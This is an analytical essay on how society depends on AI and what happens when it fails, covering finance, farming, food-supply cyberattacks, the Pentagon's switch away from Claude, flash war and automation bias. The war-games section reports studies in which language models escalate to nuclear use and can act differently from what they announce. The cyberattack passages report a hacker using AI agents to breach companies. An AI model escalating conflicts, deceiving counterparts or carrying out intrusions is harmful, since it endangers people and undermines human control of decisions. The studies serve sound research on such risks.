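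A common reply is that useful assets survive a bubble. Most American railway companies that overbuilt in the nineteenth century went bankrupt, but trains continued to use their tracks. Internet companies still use fibre-optic cable that firms laid before the dot-com crash. Wray thinks AI will leave much less behind, because the largest cost of a data centre is its chips, and faster ones may replace them within a few years. The chips are also the collateral for many of the loans. If they lose 40% of their value each year, they are worth about 22% of their original price after three years. A lender who advanced 70% of the price and has been repaid half is still owed 35%, so selling the chips would not cover the remaining debt.

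Wray is probably right about the lenders, but an old chip can still do useful work. Suppose a data centre cost $10 billion to build, brings in $1.5 billion a year and costs $0.5 billion a year to run. If its owner owes lenders $2 billion a year, the owner goes bankrupt. Someone who then buys the data centre for $3 billion makes $1 billion a year after running costs, and so has good reason to keep it running. AI services could therefore continue through a crash in which many of the people who financed them lost their money.

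AI services might not continue on the same terms under a new owner. Wray notes that many consumers use AI for free, although it costs the provider a lot to run. A new owner would probably raise prices or drop users who pay too little to cover the electricity, and companies would develop fewer new models. Customers who depend on a cheap service could lose it, though they would usually have weeks or months to find another. AI companies' share prices could also fall even if the technology proves valuable. LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst* reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, is optimistic about AI's effect on productivity but thinks the bubble could burst if the returns arrive later than investors expect.

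Share prices could fall within days, but the wider damage would be gradual, as companies cancelled construction projects, builders and suppliers lost work, and households cut back. This could happen even if the economy depended only on spending to build AI, and not on AI itself. Wray cites estimates that the AI boom accounted for 40% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, when probably few firms needed AI to operate.

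Central banks know how to respond to a crash of this kind by cutting interest rates, lending to sound banks and buying bonds. Governments can spend more or rescue important companies. Both would have less freedom than usual in late 2026. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that the Bank had just raised interest rates for the first time in over three years and expected inflation to approach 5% in 2027. Cutting rates quickly to support demand could make that inflation worse. Many governments also have high debts and would pay more to borrow.

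### When AI replaces wages

In February 2026 an investment research firm, Citrini Research, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional report dated June 2028. In it, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 has fallen by 38% from its peak. Companies have replaced office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies respond to weaker sales by replacing more workers. Well-paid professionals then struggle to repay mortgages that banks had considered very safe, and software companies default on their loans. Output still looks healthy in the national accounts, but less of it becomes income that households spend, which Citrini calls "ghost GDP".

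Citrini presented the story as a scenario, not a forecast. It is useful as a stress test, in which a bank or government assumes that something bad has happened and checks whether it could cope. The story can't show how likely its events are, because Citrini chose them.

Wray explains why cutting wages might backfire with an equation from the economist Michał Kalecki. Assume that wages are firms' only cost, workers spend everything they earn, and nobody else buys consumer goods. Let W<sub>C</sub> be the wages of people who make consumer goods and W<sub>I</sub> the wages of people who make machines and buildings. Consumer-goods firms then have

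profit = (W<sub>C</sub> + W<sub>I</sub>) − W<sub>C</sub> = W<sub>I</sub>.

If W<sub>C</sub> is 70 and W<sub>I</sub> is 30, consumer-goods firms sell goods for 100 and make a profit of 30. A single firm that halves its wage bill keeps nearly all the saving. But if AI halves every firm's wage bill, consumer-goods firms sell only 50 worth of goods and pay 35 in wages, so their profit falls to 15. If AI did all the work, they would have no wage-earning customers and no profit.

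The equation also shows that spending by others can prevent that result. Wray points out that spending by owners and by a government running a deficit would add to profits. Critics of Citrini similarly objected that if AI lets firms produce the same goods with fewer workers, the saved wages go to somebody, such as shareholders, AI companies or customers who pay lower prices. In the example, demand recovers if the recipients spend another 50, or if prices halve, since 50 then buys what 100 did before. The objection is right about the long run, but lower prices help people with mortgages less, because their payments don't fall too. Rich shareholders also tend to spend a smaller share of the money than the workers who lost it would have.

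The trading firm Citadel Securities questioned the speed of the scenario. It argued that if companies everywhere tried to replace their workers at once, they would bid up the price of computing until some workers were cheaper than AI. It added that firms adopt new technology gradually and that cheaper production usually raises demand. The employment data fit Citadel's view better so far. Employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI has weakened, but there is no sign of the general fall in employment that Citrini describes.

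Gopinath suggested in 2024 that AI might not cause the next recession but could deepen an ordinary one, a more modest argument that seems more plausible. Companies invest in automation when times are good and keep their staff while profits are high, then dismiss them when sales fall and don't hire them back. AI could extend this pattern to skilled office work. She thought it could also worsen a downturn through herding in financial markets and through supply chains, where an AI system trained on normal years might order far too much or too little when conditions changed.

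Research on earlier automation partly supports her. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that nearly all the American jobs lost in routine occupations since the 1980s disappeared around recessions. But Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 71 recessions in 17 countries and found that, in recent decades outside the United States, industries with more routine work or more robots didn't recover jobs more slowly. So the pattern she fears may be due as much to American employment practices as to technology.

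A loss of demand would be gradual by almost any standard. It would show up in monthly unemployment figures, and the crisis Citrini describes takes about two years. A financial panic about future job losses could still be sudden, because investors can sell as soon as they expect them. Demand could fall even if companies had kept their fallbacks, but only while AI kept working.

Governments have replaced lost wages quickly before. American unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020, well above Citrini's 10.2%, yet households' total income after tax rose that month because the government sent cheques and increased unemployment benefits. Gopinath recommends preparing such support in advance, along with retraining and tax rules that don't favour machines over workers. The harder problem would be paying for this support if the jobs never came back. In 2020 governments borrowed, expecting most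 people to return to work and pay taxes again. If AI replaced workers permanently, governments would have to tax the companies and shareholders who now received the income, and some of them could move that income abroad.

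## Agriculture and food supply

A government can replace lost wages by sending people money, but the money is useful only if there is food to buy. Farms now rely on very different things to produce food than they once did.

Manheim compares an old family farm with a modern one. The old farm needed the family, a blacksmith to make horseshoes and ploughs, and animals to pull the ploughs. Losing any of these would eventually have stopped the farm, but a farmer whose horse went lame could usually borrow a healthy one from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellites to steer its tractors, factories to make the chips inside them, and remote servers to run machine learning on its data. If the satellite signal fails, neighbouring farms lose it at the same time, so a farmer can't borrow a replacement from a neighbour.

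The comparison slightly understates how vulnerable older farms were. In the autumn of 1872, horse flu broke out near Toronto and spread across most of North America, leaving whole districts with hardly any horses fit for work for weeks at a time. But the flu took months to cross the continent, whereas a satellite signal can fail across a whole region within an hour.

### A season on a digitised farm

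Suppose a farm grows crops, keeps dairy cows and automates as much as it can. The table lists AI and satellite positioning separately because a tractor that steers itself in straight lines needs precise positions but hardly any AI.

| Stage | If AI or its remote servers fail | If satellite positioning fails |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | Changes little, since the farmer can reuse last year's plan | Can stop work if the planter is too wide to steer by eye |
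| Irrigation | Lowers yield if the farmer misjudges the water. Stops work if only a server can switch on the pumps | Changes little |
| Feeding and milking | Can stop work if software controls the feed | Changes nothing |
| Spraying | Raises costs, because the farmer sprays the whole field instead of single weeds | Raises costs, because the passes overlap |
| Harvest | Changes little | Changes little for grain, but lowers the yield of peanuts |
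| Storage | Changes little for dry grain, but can spoil chilled food | Changes nothing |
| Delivery | Lorries still run, but shops may get the wrong goods | Slows drivers down |

Peanuts are an exception at harvest. They grow underground, so the driver has to follow the planted row exactly. *Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA* (Griffin, Knipp and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which steering by hand reduced the yield by 11%.

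Buffer time is shortest for animals, because cows need feeding and milking every day, while a field can often go several days without water. Swiss newspapers reported in 2024 that a ransomware attack had cut a dairy farmer off from his milking robot's data. He could still milk his cows, but he realised too late that a calf had died inside one of them, and the cow could not be saved.

In 2022, a group of researchers on agriculture and global risk gave an early warning that AI could make farms fail at the same time. They expected commercial farms to rely on a few machine-learning platforms, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which an attacker could use to harm huge areas of cropland. These two platforms are weak examples because developers can run them on their own computers, so an outage at the companies behind them wouldn't stop a farm, though a hidden flaw in either could still affect many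 farms.

The group also described how a single error could ruin a harvest if the same software waters and fertilises the same variety of crop over a large area. The model could apply far too much fertiliser everywhere and damage the soil. This common-mode failure would probably be gradual, since farmers would have weeks to notice that their plants looked wrong. The researchers recommended testing such systems on closely supervised farms first. The best-documented failures since then have involved lost signals and hacked equipment rather than errors by a farming model.

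### The solar storm of May 2024

On 10 May 2024, the strongest solar storm in about twenty years reached Earth while farmers in the American Midwest were planting corn. It disturbed the upper atmosphere, which satellite signals pass through. Live Science's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* (2025) reports that GPS positions in the central states were wrong by up to 70 metres. The worst errors lasted about six hours, and smaller ones up to two days. Planters that use satellite guidance often need to be accurate to within an inch.

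When the Gannon solar storm disrupted GPS in May 2024, many farmers couldn't simply steer by hand. Planters used to have arms that scratched a line in the soil for the driver to follow on the next pass. GPS guidance made these markers unnecessary, which allowed manufacturers to build much wider planters (farmdoc daily, *How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?*, 2024). A Minnesota farmer told MPR News that her John Deere had no switch for planting manually (*Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars*, 2026). Forecasters had warned airlines and power companies about the storm but not farmers, many of whom thought their machines had broken.

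Other farmers kept planting, but in crooked rows. One chain of dealerships warned that anyone who had planted while the GPS signal was inaccurate would have problems at harvest, according to 404 Media's *Solar Storm Knocks Out Tractor GPS Systems During Peak Planting Season*. A system that kept running with wrong positions may have been worse for those farmers than one that stopped.

Griffin and colleagues used a model farm to estimate the losses, because nobody had counted the acres that farmers left unplanted. A 12-row planter sows about 16 acres an hour, so a four-hour outage delays planting on 64 acres. In Illinois, an acre planted that week should yield about 199 bushels, compared with 150 if planted three weeks later. A three-week delay would therefore lose the farm about 3,100 bushels, worth $12,400. If the farmer catches up the following week, the loss is about $2,100.

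They didn't know how many farms had lost their signal either, so they assumed it was between a quarter and three quarters of those with satellite guidance. This gives a total loss across 12 states of $69.6 million to $1.7 billion. MPR News reports more than a billion dollars, Live Science more than $500 million, and NSF's *Space weather impacts on GPS extend to polar regions* hundreds of millions. All these figures are possible, but none is well established. Griffin also told NASA (2025) that affected farms lost about $17,000 on average. That is close to the model's worst case for an Illinois farm with a larger planter, so the average may be too high. Soon after the storm, a farm lender quoted in AgWeb's *Solar Storms Knocked Connected Machines Offline* had heard only of scattered delays.

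Even the highest estimate, 424 million bushels, is about 3% of the American corn crop of roughly 15 billion bushels, and the lowest is about 0.1%. The average yield per acre that year was a record. A sudden failure in the middle of planting therefore cost some farmers a lot of money but did not noticeably affect the food supply.

The storm is better evidence about dependence. In 2010 Griffin estimated that losing satellite guidance for an entire season would cost the Midwest about $500 million, assuming that farms would return to the efficiency they had before adopting it. He and his colleagues now reject this assumption, because guidance has become integral to how farms work and losing it can halt planting altogether. Their estimated range for the cost of an outage of about four hours in 2024 includes $500 million.

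Farms don't seem to have become less vulnerable since. Experts told MPR News in June 2026 that there had been no widespread upgrades. Space Daily's *November 2025 geomagnetic superstorm 30 ft GPS errors (farming impacts)* reports that another storm in November 2025 caused GPS errors of more than 10 metres in parts of the United States, but it came outside the corn-planting season.

### Attacks on food companies

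At the end of May 2021, criminals attacked JBS, the world's largest meat processor, with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. JBS closed its American beef plants, which handled about a fifth of the country's beef. Its backup servers still worked, and all its plants were running again within four days. JBS said it had lost less than a day's production, although it paid the criminals $11 million. Cattle can usually wait a few days for slaughter, and shops and warehouses had meat in stock.

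An attack can also hurt farmers by disrupting a supplier. In 2022, ransomware hit the tractor maker AGCO during planting season, and several dealers couldn't look up or order parts, according to Silicon UK's *Agricultural Equipment Maker Hit By Ransomware Attack*. The FBI had warned two weeks earlier that criminals might attack at planting time because farm businesses would be more willing to pay a ransom then.

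The attack on French supermarkets on the night of 11 October 2026 destroyed food directly. Contractors monitor the refrigerators in many shops through controllers connected to the internet. Hackers got into some of these controllers and set off long defrost cycles, which heated the food, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. The attack disrupted 700 stores. NDTV Profit's *France Supermarkets Hit By Cyberattack As Hackers Raise Fridge Temperatures To 50°C* (2026) reports that some units stayed at up to 50°C for around six hours, and that the head of Intermarché thought losses across the country could reach tens of millions of euros.

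One manager in Normandy had his equipment running again the same day, but he threw out €3,000 worth of food and expected to need nearly a week to restock. Two shops in Alsace lost €270,000 worth of food between them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*. But Carrefour had trouble at only 80 of its 6,000 stores, so most people could shop elsewhere. When hackers disrupted deliveries at Britain's Co-op in 2025, the company gave priority to shops in remote places, including islands, where people had few alternatives.

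The refrigerators failed together because their controllers had similar weaknesses. The manufacturer, Danfoss, said most of the affected devices were old models that no longer received security updates and that it had long advised shops to replace them, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine adds that researchers had shown in August how an attacker could turn off the cooling on one Danfoss model while faking the temperature readings. Such an attack could be more dangerous than the October shutdown, because shops might sell the spoiled food.

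Some details remain uncertain. Prosecutors said the attack had caused fires, but Intermarché's parent company had received no reports of fires at its own stores, according to Eastern Eye's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack that overheated fridges and destroyed food*. The newsletter Obsolete (2026) says similar attacks followed in six more countries. NDTV Profit, citing Reuters, reports that nobody had established a link with an incident at a Dutch supermarket group around the same time.

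None of this required the shops to depend on AI. Ravi Venkatesan, a former chairman of Microsoft India, asked in Hindustan Times why the refrigerators were on the internet at all and argued that such equipment should at least be able to work offline.

AI agents carried out most of an intrusion at Deere, which makes John Deere tractors. Starting in late September 2026, a hacker used the agents to attack more than 1,200 shopping websites and broke into those of over 100 companies, at a cost of about $50 each. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* reports that Deere told Reuters it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. Breaking into a company's website is very different from taking control of its tractors, and there is no public evidence that the hacker controlled any tractors.

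An attack on tractors is still a reasonable worry. Deere's deputy head of security said in Help Net Security's *Protecting farms from hackers* (2025) that many systems in farm machinery stay in use far longer than most technology and get few or no updates, much like the French refrigerators. Farm machines can also be disabled from a distance. In 2022, Russian troops took combine harvesters from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and later found that someone had locked them remotely, CNN reported.

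### Farming without electricity or industry

A worldwide loss of electricity and industry would be far worse than losing AI, so its effect on crops can serve as an outer bound on how much a technological failure could reduce food production. Researchers linked to ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, study how people could eat after a global catastrophe. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how much less corn, rice, soybean and wheat an acre would produce without electricity and industry. They used a statistical model of how yields vary with inputs such as fertiliser, pesticides and machinery, then reduced those inputs in the model.

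In the first year, farmers ration their remaining fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, and yields fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once these run out, yields are 35% to 48% below normal. Some regions in Europe and the Americas could lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose less because their farms use fewer of these inputs.

The real losses might be larger. Farms that have never had much fertiliser or machinery have the tools, animals and skills to work without them, but a farm in Iowa that suddenly lost its diesel would have no horses to replace its tractor. Griffin found the same problem in his own 2010 estimate. The figures also describe crops in the field, which people would still have to harvest, process and transport.

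Losing AI alone would leave farmers with their diesel, fertiliser and pesticides, so it should reduce yields by much less than losing those inputs would. It could cause losses on that scale only if it also disabled something else, such as power grids, in most of the world for months.

### Stocks, seasons and low-tech farms

In recent years, the grain left over worldwide at the end of each season has equalled about 30% of a year's use, or between three and four months' supply, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. But people eat only about 42% of the world's grain directly, and much of the rest feeds animals or becomes fuel. If all the stored grain went to people, it would last more than eight months. Even a harvest 48% below normal would provide more grain than people eat directly.

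These calculations assume that grain reaches whoever needs it. But China holds around half of the world's stocks, and exporting countries often restrict sales when they fear a shortage.

People would also have months to respond, because crops are harvested long after they are planted. If American farmers couldn't plant in May, the shortage would begin after the autumn harvest should have come in. Meanwhile, farmers in Argentina and Brazil could plant more, and governments could buy grain or discourage people from feeding it to animals. But restoring production takes just as long. Even if engineers repaired a satellite system in a week, a farmer who had missed the planting season might have to wait until the next year.

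Farms that use little technology are a weaker buffer against an AI failure than one would expect from their number. About 475 million of the world's 570 million farms are small, and probably few of them use much AI, but they grow only about a third of the world's food. About a third of farms in Illinois use satellite guidance, but across the United States farmers use it on about 70% of the land they plant. The largest farms are the most automated, and they also grow much of the grain that other countries import.

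A sudden failure is more dangerous after food leaves the farm, where buffer time is much shorter. Supermarkets may have only a few days' supply of fresh food, and they need refrigeration, electronic payments and software that sends orders to warehouses. If mills, lorries and shops all stopped working, people could go hungry within a week or two, even in a country with months of grain in its silos.

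## Defence

War is one of the few things that could stop mills, lorries and shops all at once. AI could make a war worse if armed forces lost an AI system they relied on, or if automated systems on opposing sides reacted to each other faster than commanders could intervene. A fallback helps with the first danger but not the second, in which every system may be working as intended.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

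The US armed forces use language models mainly to process more information than analysts could read. Their main intelligence platform is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir operates. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* describes how analysts use Maven to organise satellite images and drone footage, then feed the data into Claude and other models to identify possible targets. Officials also use it to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, explains in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude had no connection to weapons and worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software. In Ukraine, both sides put simpler AI on some drones so they can keep following their targets after jamming cuts the link to the pilot.

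On 27 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic had refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk*, by Manson and Eastland, reports that Claude soon became central to the American operations and that until recently no other AI system could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud.

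A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple. The work around the model took much longer, because staff had to rebuild their tools and any replacement needed security approval. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved by 10 September (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order and more than five weeks past his deadline, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

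Accounts conflict on how disruptive the switch was. Michael said that Maven had switched "months ago" and that troops preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. Palantir's technology chief said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reasons to make the switch sound easy. The BBC's sources, several of them anonymous, said that the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran in late September.

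Whoever is right, the Pentagon had seven months to change models and kept using the old one for most of that time, so this was a much milder test than a sudden loss would have been. If Claude had disappeared on the first day of the war, the Pentagon would have needed more than a month to start replacing it. The aircraft and missiles would still have worked, but analysts would have had to read more reports and study more images themselves, and they would probably have found fewer targets each day.

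Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", whichever company made it. The Pentagon now uses several. The contractor Lockheed Martin said it did not depend on a single supplier of language models for any of its work, according to KIOS's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

The legal dispute was partly about how much control a supplier keeps over a model after selling it. In September a federal appeals court upheld one of the government's two orders labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, although a judge in California had struck down the other. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that, according to the majority, the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude to stop it doing national security work. The government had dropped its claim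 that Anthropic could tamper with the military version once it was installed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. If the government was right to drop that claim about tampering, a model on a classified network is harder to withdraw overnight than Fable 5 was, because its maker cannot switch it off.

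### When Starlink stopped

The 2025 outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, shows what happens when an army suddenly loses a commercial service in the middle of a war, although Starlink isn't AI. Ukrainian forces use thousands of Starlink terminals to communicate and to fly some of their drones. On the night of 24 July 2025 an internal software failure took Starlink down worldwide. According to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025), Ukrainian forces lost the service along the entire front for two and a half hours.

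Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said his crews kept flying missions without live video during the Starlink outage. Another drone commander said his unit postponed several operations. The founder of a Ukrainian system that collects video from drone crews said that without the internet, the ability to fight was "practically gone". Brovdi's account suggests that this is too strong, at least for one night. But Russian troops were also using Starlink, illegally, so the outage may have hurt both sides and left neither well placed to exploit it.

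In February 2026 only the Russians lost Starlink, when SpaceX agreed with Ukraine to block every terminal in the country that Ukraine had not approved. Russian units went back to radio and to cables laid behind the front. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, expected this to cause inefficiency but not a collapse of command. By 9 February the Russians were bringing their own terminals to the front in large numbers, according to the Polish research institute OSW (2026). Yet Ukraine retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, its most successful offensive since the summer of 2023, according to The Insider's *No connection*. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the loss of Starlink, because the Russian government placed new restrictions that month on Telegram, a messaging app its soldiers relied on.

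A hospital that goes back to paper for a week can usually catch up afterwards, but an army may lose ground that restoring the service won't win back. In war, buffer time therefore depends partly on how quickly the enemy notices the failure and attacks.

### Training for degraded conditions

Armed forces expect their enemies to jam radios and satellite signals, so they practise without them more than most organisations do. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring officers to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because of worries about attacks on GPS. Crews also rehearse with broken equipment and missing commanders. This practice preserves skills that would otherwise fade.

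Some of this training also covers the loss of AI, because a unit that has practised without a network has also practised without any AI model that runs in a distant data centre. That training is less useful for a headquarters where the network works but the model doesn't, or where the model gives wrong answers. There is little public evidence that forces rehearse either case. One American official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wanted them to learn a new skill, but the rule gives them no practice at working without AI. Another official told her that a task that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government computers, so at least some offices do not yet depend heavily on AI.

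### Flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, made the best-known argument about a "flash war" in his 2018 book *Army of None*. In his account, each side automates because it expects to lose if it is slower. Each keeps its software secret, so nobody can test how the two systems will behave together. One system makes a mistake, the other responds, and the exchange escalates before commanders understand what started it.

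Scharre draws on automated trading, including the flash crash of 2010. A simpler example of the mechanism comes from 2011, when two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for a textbook about flies. One always charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other always charged about 1.2706 times the first's. Each round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.2706, or about 1.27, which would take a $50 book past $23 million in 55 rounds. The book did reach that price before anyone stepped in. Neither program had a fault, and either would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price. Two air-defence systems that each answered an attack with a slightly stronger one could escalate in the same way.

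The analogy is weakest on how the spiral ends, because a flash war would be harder to stop and undo than a flash crash. An exchange can pause trading for everyone, but nobody has the authority to stop both armies. Their leaders can telephone each other, though each may fear that the other will use a pause to strike. Exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades of the 2010 crash, but nobody can undo the deaths from a missile strike.

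In other respects it would be easier to stop. Computers can exchange orders in milliseconds, but a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs 40 minutes to cover 100 kilometres, and a nuclear missile needs about half an hour to reach another continent. Commanders often have time to stop the next launch, even if they may not be able to recall the last one. Weapons also run out. A warship that carries 90 missiles and fires one every ten seconds has none left after 15 minutes, whereas high-frequency traders could pass the same contracts back and forth thousands of times.

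These limits don't apply to cyberattacks, which can cross the world in less than a second and which an attacker can copy for free. They are also little reassurance about nuclear weapons, because the first few used could do enormous damage. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use these weapons. But the paper also points out that AI could still shape the information and options that reach the people who decide.

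### War games with language models

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early war game in which five language models ran fictional countries during a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a conflict. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a more detailed experiment, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew. The table shows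 the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once, deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up.

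Jensen and colleagues got much less alarming results with a different method. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In crises between states, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, though they chose to threaten it in 8% to 22%.

Part of the gap exists because one rate is per answer and the other is per game. Payne's games averaged just under 16 turns, and a model with an independent 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would choose it at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98<sup>16</sup>). A large difference remains. Payne's models could lose to an opponent who threatened and deceived them, which probably pushed them further than a single multiple-choice question would.

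For anyone who wants advice from these models, their inconsistency may be more worrying than their aggression. When Jensen and colleagues repeated the same crisis question five times, the models gave the same answer every time on only 43% of questions. On 24%, they chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once wouldn't know that the next answer might be different.

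Neither experiment tests flash war. In Payne's game, both sides chose at the same time in fixed rounds, so neither side could gain by reacting faster, and no human commander tried to stop them. Jensen and colleagues asked single questions, with no opponent who could respond, and had no human answers for comparison. In earlier research they cite, models in a simulated conflict between the United States and China could be more aggressive than national security experts.

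### The false alarm of 1983

Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983 when its computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were very tense because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors.

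Petrov later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it, and that ground radar showed nothing. His reasoning was statistically sound. If the chance of an American attack on a given night was one in 100,000, and the satellites raised a false alarm one night in 1,000, an alarm would mean only about a 1% chance that an attack was under way, even if the satellites never missed a real one. Petrov, however, recalled putting the odds at about fifty-fifty.

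People often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, which may be too generous because he couldn't have ordered a launch. His superiors would have had to believe the warning, and they too might have waited for radar confirmation. A computer could also have taken account of the number of missiles if its designers had thought of it, but Petrov could use knowledge that nobody had built into the system.

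Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, suggests that many people would have acted differently. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events. Students with a usually reliable aid caught only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to flag them. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments showed was wrong, students took it about 65% of the time.

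Trained soldiers make similar mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and shot the jet down, killing both men on board. Less than two weeks later another Patriot unit killed an American pilot. An official review found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust it.

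But human judgement doesn't always help. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. A person checking a machine is most useful if, like Petrov, they have a second source of information, some time and a good understanding of how the machine goes wrong. Replacing a model removes that understanding for a while. Kahn worries that people who have learned to look for Claude's mistakes will miss the different ones that its successor makes.

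### How far a military failure could spread

A military failure could lead to a wider collapse by starting or enlarging a war that destroys power stations, ports and refineries. War also makes the fifth premise of the case for collapse more likely to be true, because repair crews can't work safely under fire and the enemy can destroy the same equipment again. Since weapons would do the damage, the war could harm people who don't depend on AI, and a nuclear war could cause a collapse even in countries that hardly use it.

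A conventional war doesn't necessarily cause a collapse. Russia has attacked Ukraine's power grid repeatedly since October 2022. The attacks have caused long blackouts, but engineers have kept restoring power, and the government, banks and railways have continued to work.

Accidents between armed rivals can also stay small if one side waits before retaliating. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile that flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state. It had no warhead and nobody died. Pakistan tracked the missile and protested but did not fire back, and two days later India admitted the mistake. The incident resembled the accidents in Payne's game, except that the people on the other side held back. A system set to retaliate automatically might have fired before India explained the launch.

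Cyber weapons have already spread from a war to the civilian economy. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that destroyed data on computers in Ukraine and then spread to companies around the world. The American government put the damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost nearly all of its network and handled cargo by hand while it rebuilt thousands of machines in about ten days. To recover, Maersk needed the directory that controlled access to its network. The only surviving copy was on a computer in Ghana that a power cut had happened to disconnect before the attack.

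## Education and the skills a fallback needs

Maersk needed only one surviving copy of its directory, because engineers could copy it to every machine that needed it. But each person has to learn a skill separately, so if the last people who can plan a ship's cargo by hand retire, each of their successors will need months or years to learn the job.

Education affects the risk of collapse slowly. Schools could close for a week without much lasting harm, but a child who starts school in 2026 may still be working in the 2080s. If a machine fails in 2060, whether anyone can take over could depend on whether schools taught the necessary skills decades earlier.

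### Bainbridge's ironies

By the early 1980s, computers did much of the work in chemical plants, power stations and aircraft cockpits. Engineers usually kept a human operator to watch the equipment and take over if something went wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that this gave the operator a nearly impossible job.

An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new level of output with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has only watched the automation for years may have become a beginner again. But operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

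The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. People also can't watch a display closely for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens on it, and automation bias makes them too trusting as well. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but somebody has to notice if the alarms fail, and FirstEnergy's operators didn't in 2003. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

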